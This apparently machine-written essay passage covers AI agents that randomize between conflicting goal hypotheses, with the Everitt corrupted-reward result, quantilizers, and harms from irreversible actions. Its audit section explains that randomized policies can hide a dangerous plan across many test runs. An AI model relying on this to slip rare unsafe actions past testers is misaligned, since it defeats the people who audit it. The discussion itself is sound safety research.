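Suppose somebody tells an assistant to "cut the last section", which might mean shortening it or removing it. The most natural objection to randomizing on matters of value is that tossing a coin here would be absurd if the assistant could ask. Let the right action be worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and suppose asking lowers the payoff by $x$. If the answer is right with probability $p$ whichever goal is true, asking is worth $p - x$, against 0.5 for the coin. With $p = 0.9$ and $x = 0.1$, asking is worth 0.8.

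Stuart Armstrong's work on concept extrapolation, his term for extending a goal to situations that training didn't cover, takes this route. Of the CoinRun agents described earlier, one averaged its hypotheses about the goal, and another, which did better, learned from a human which hypothesis was right. Neither chose between them by coin toss. Where the hypotheses conflict, as with the gem and the line, a designer could instead give them to the maxmin program, which would return the coin toss.

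Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can do better than randomizing if it has other sources of information about reward. In their ordinary setting, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it can't check a corrupt reward against other evidence. Suppose it can also learn about a state from elsewhere, through a supervisor's evaluation or stories that describe what people value. If it can learn about every state either from a state it knows is not corrupt or from more than $2q$ other states, where $q$ is the maximum number of corrupt states, a majority vote gives the true reward. With at most one corrupt state, three sources are enough. The agent then learns the reward in finite time and its average regret falls to zero, whereas the bound for the randomizing agent stays at 0.06 however long it runs. Everitt and colleagues suggest randomizing when this extra information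 isn't available, and note that agents are often much easier to build without it.

Asking a person can fail in the same way as the reward signal. In one of their examples, the agent infers what a person wants from that person's actions, but it misperceives those actions in one state. All its evidence in that state suggests that the person likes being there, so it stays and gets the worst possible result. The main advantage of a random choice here is that it doesn't depend on anyone's answer.

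An agent can also do something safe, or nothing at all. In the maze the zigzag is worth 0.4 and the coin 0.5, but only if touching the wrong object does no harm. If the wrong object does harm $h$, the coin is worth $(1-h)/2$ under either reward. It then beats the zigzag only if $h$ is below 0.2, and touching nothing only if $h$ is below 1. An agent whose mistakes do more harm than its successes do good should therefore not toss a coin between conflicting goals. This is often the case with actions that can't be undone. Quantilizers partly avoid the problem because they draw only from actions that the designer already trusts.

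### Prediction and audit

Even where a randomized policy has the best guarantee, it is harder to test than a deterministic one. A tester needs only one run to learn what a deterministic agent will always do in a given maze. To have a good chance of distinguishing a policy that chooses the gem half the time from one that chooses it 60% of the time, the tester needs about 200 runs. In the example with 1,000 plans, if the best-scoring plan is dangerous, an agent that always takes that plan would reveal the danger on its first run. A quantilizer that draws from the top 100 plans has a 37% chance of never choosing it in 100 test runs.

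A partial reply is that testers don't have to rely on watching the policy act. The maxmin program outputs explicit probabilities, so an auditor can check that they achieve the guarantee. With a quantilizer that has 100 plans, people can inspect the list and remove any plan they dislike before the draw. A language model has far too many possible responses for this, so its auditors have to sample, whether or not anyone intended the randomness as a hedge.

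Grand-Clément worries that practitioners will ask why a random number generator chose a patient's treatment, and this is harder to answer. The designer can record each random number so that every decision can be reproduced, and can show that the probabilities were the best available before the draw. This justifies the policy to a hospital better than it explains to a patient why they got their treatment. If anyone who can see the numbers could influence the goal, the designer also has to keep them secret until the run is over, because randomizing is no hedge against someone who can predict the draws. An auditor who needs to approve each action in advance must therefore have no influence over the goal.
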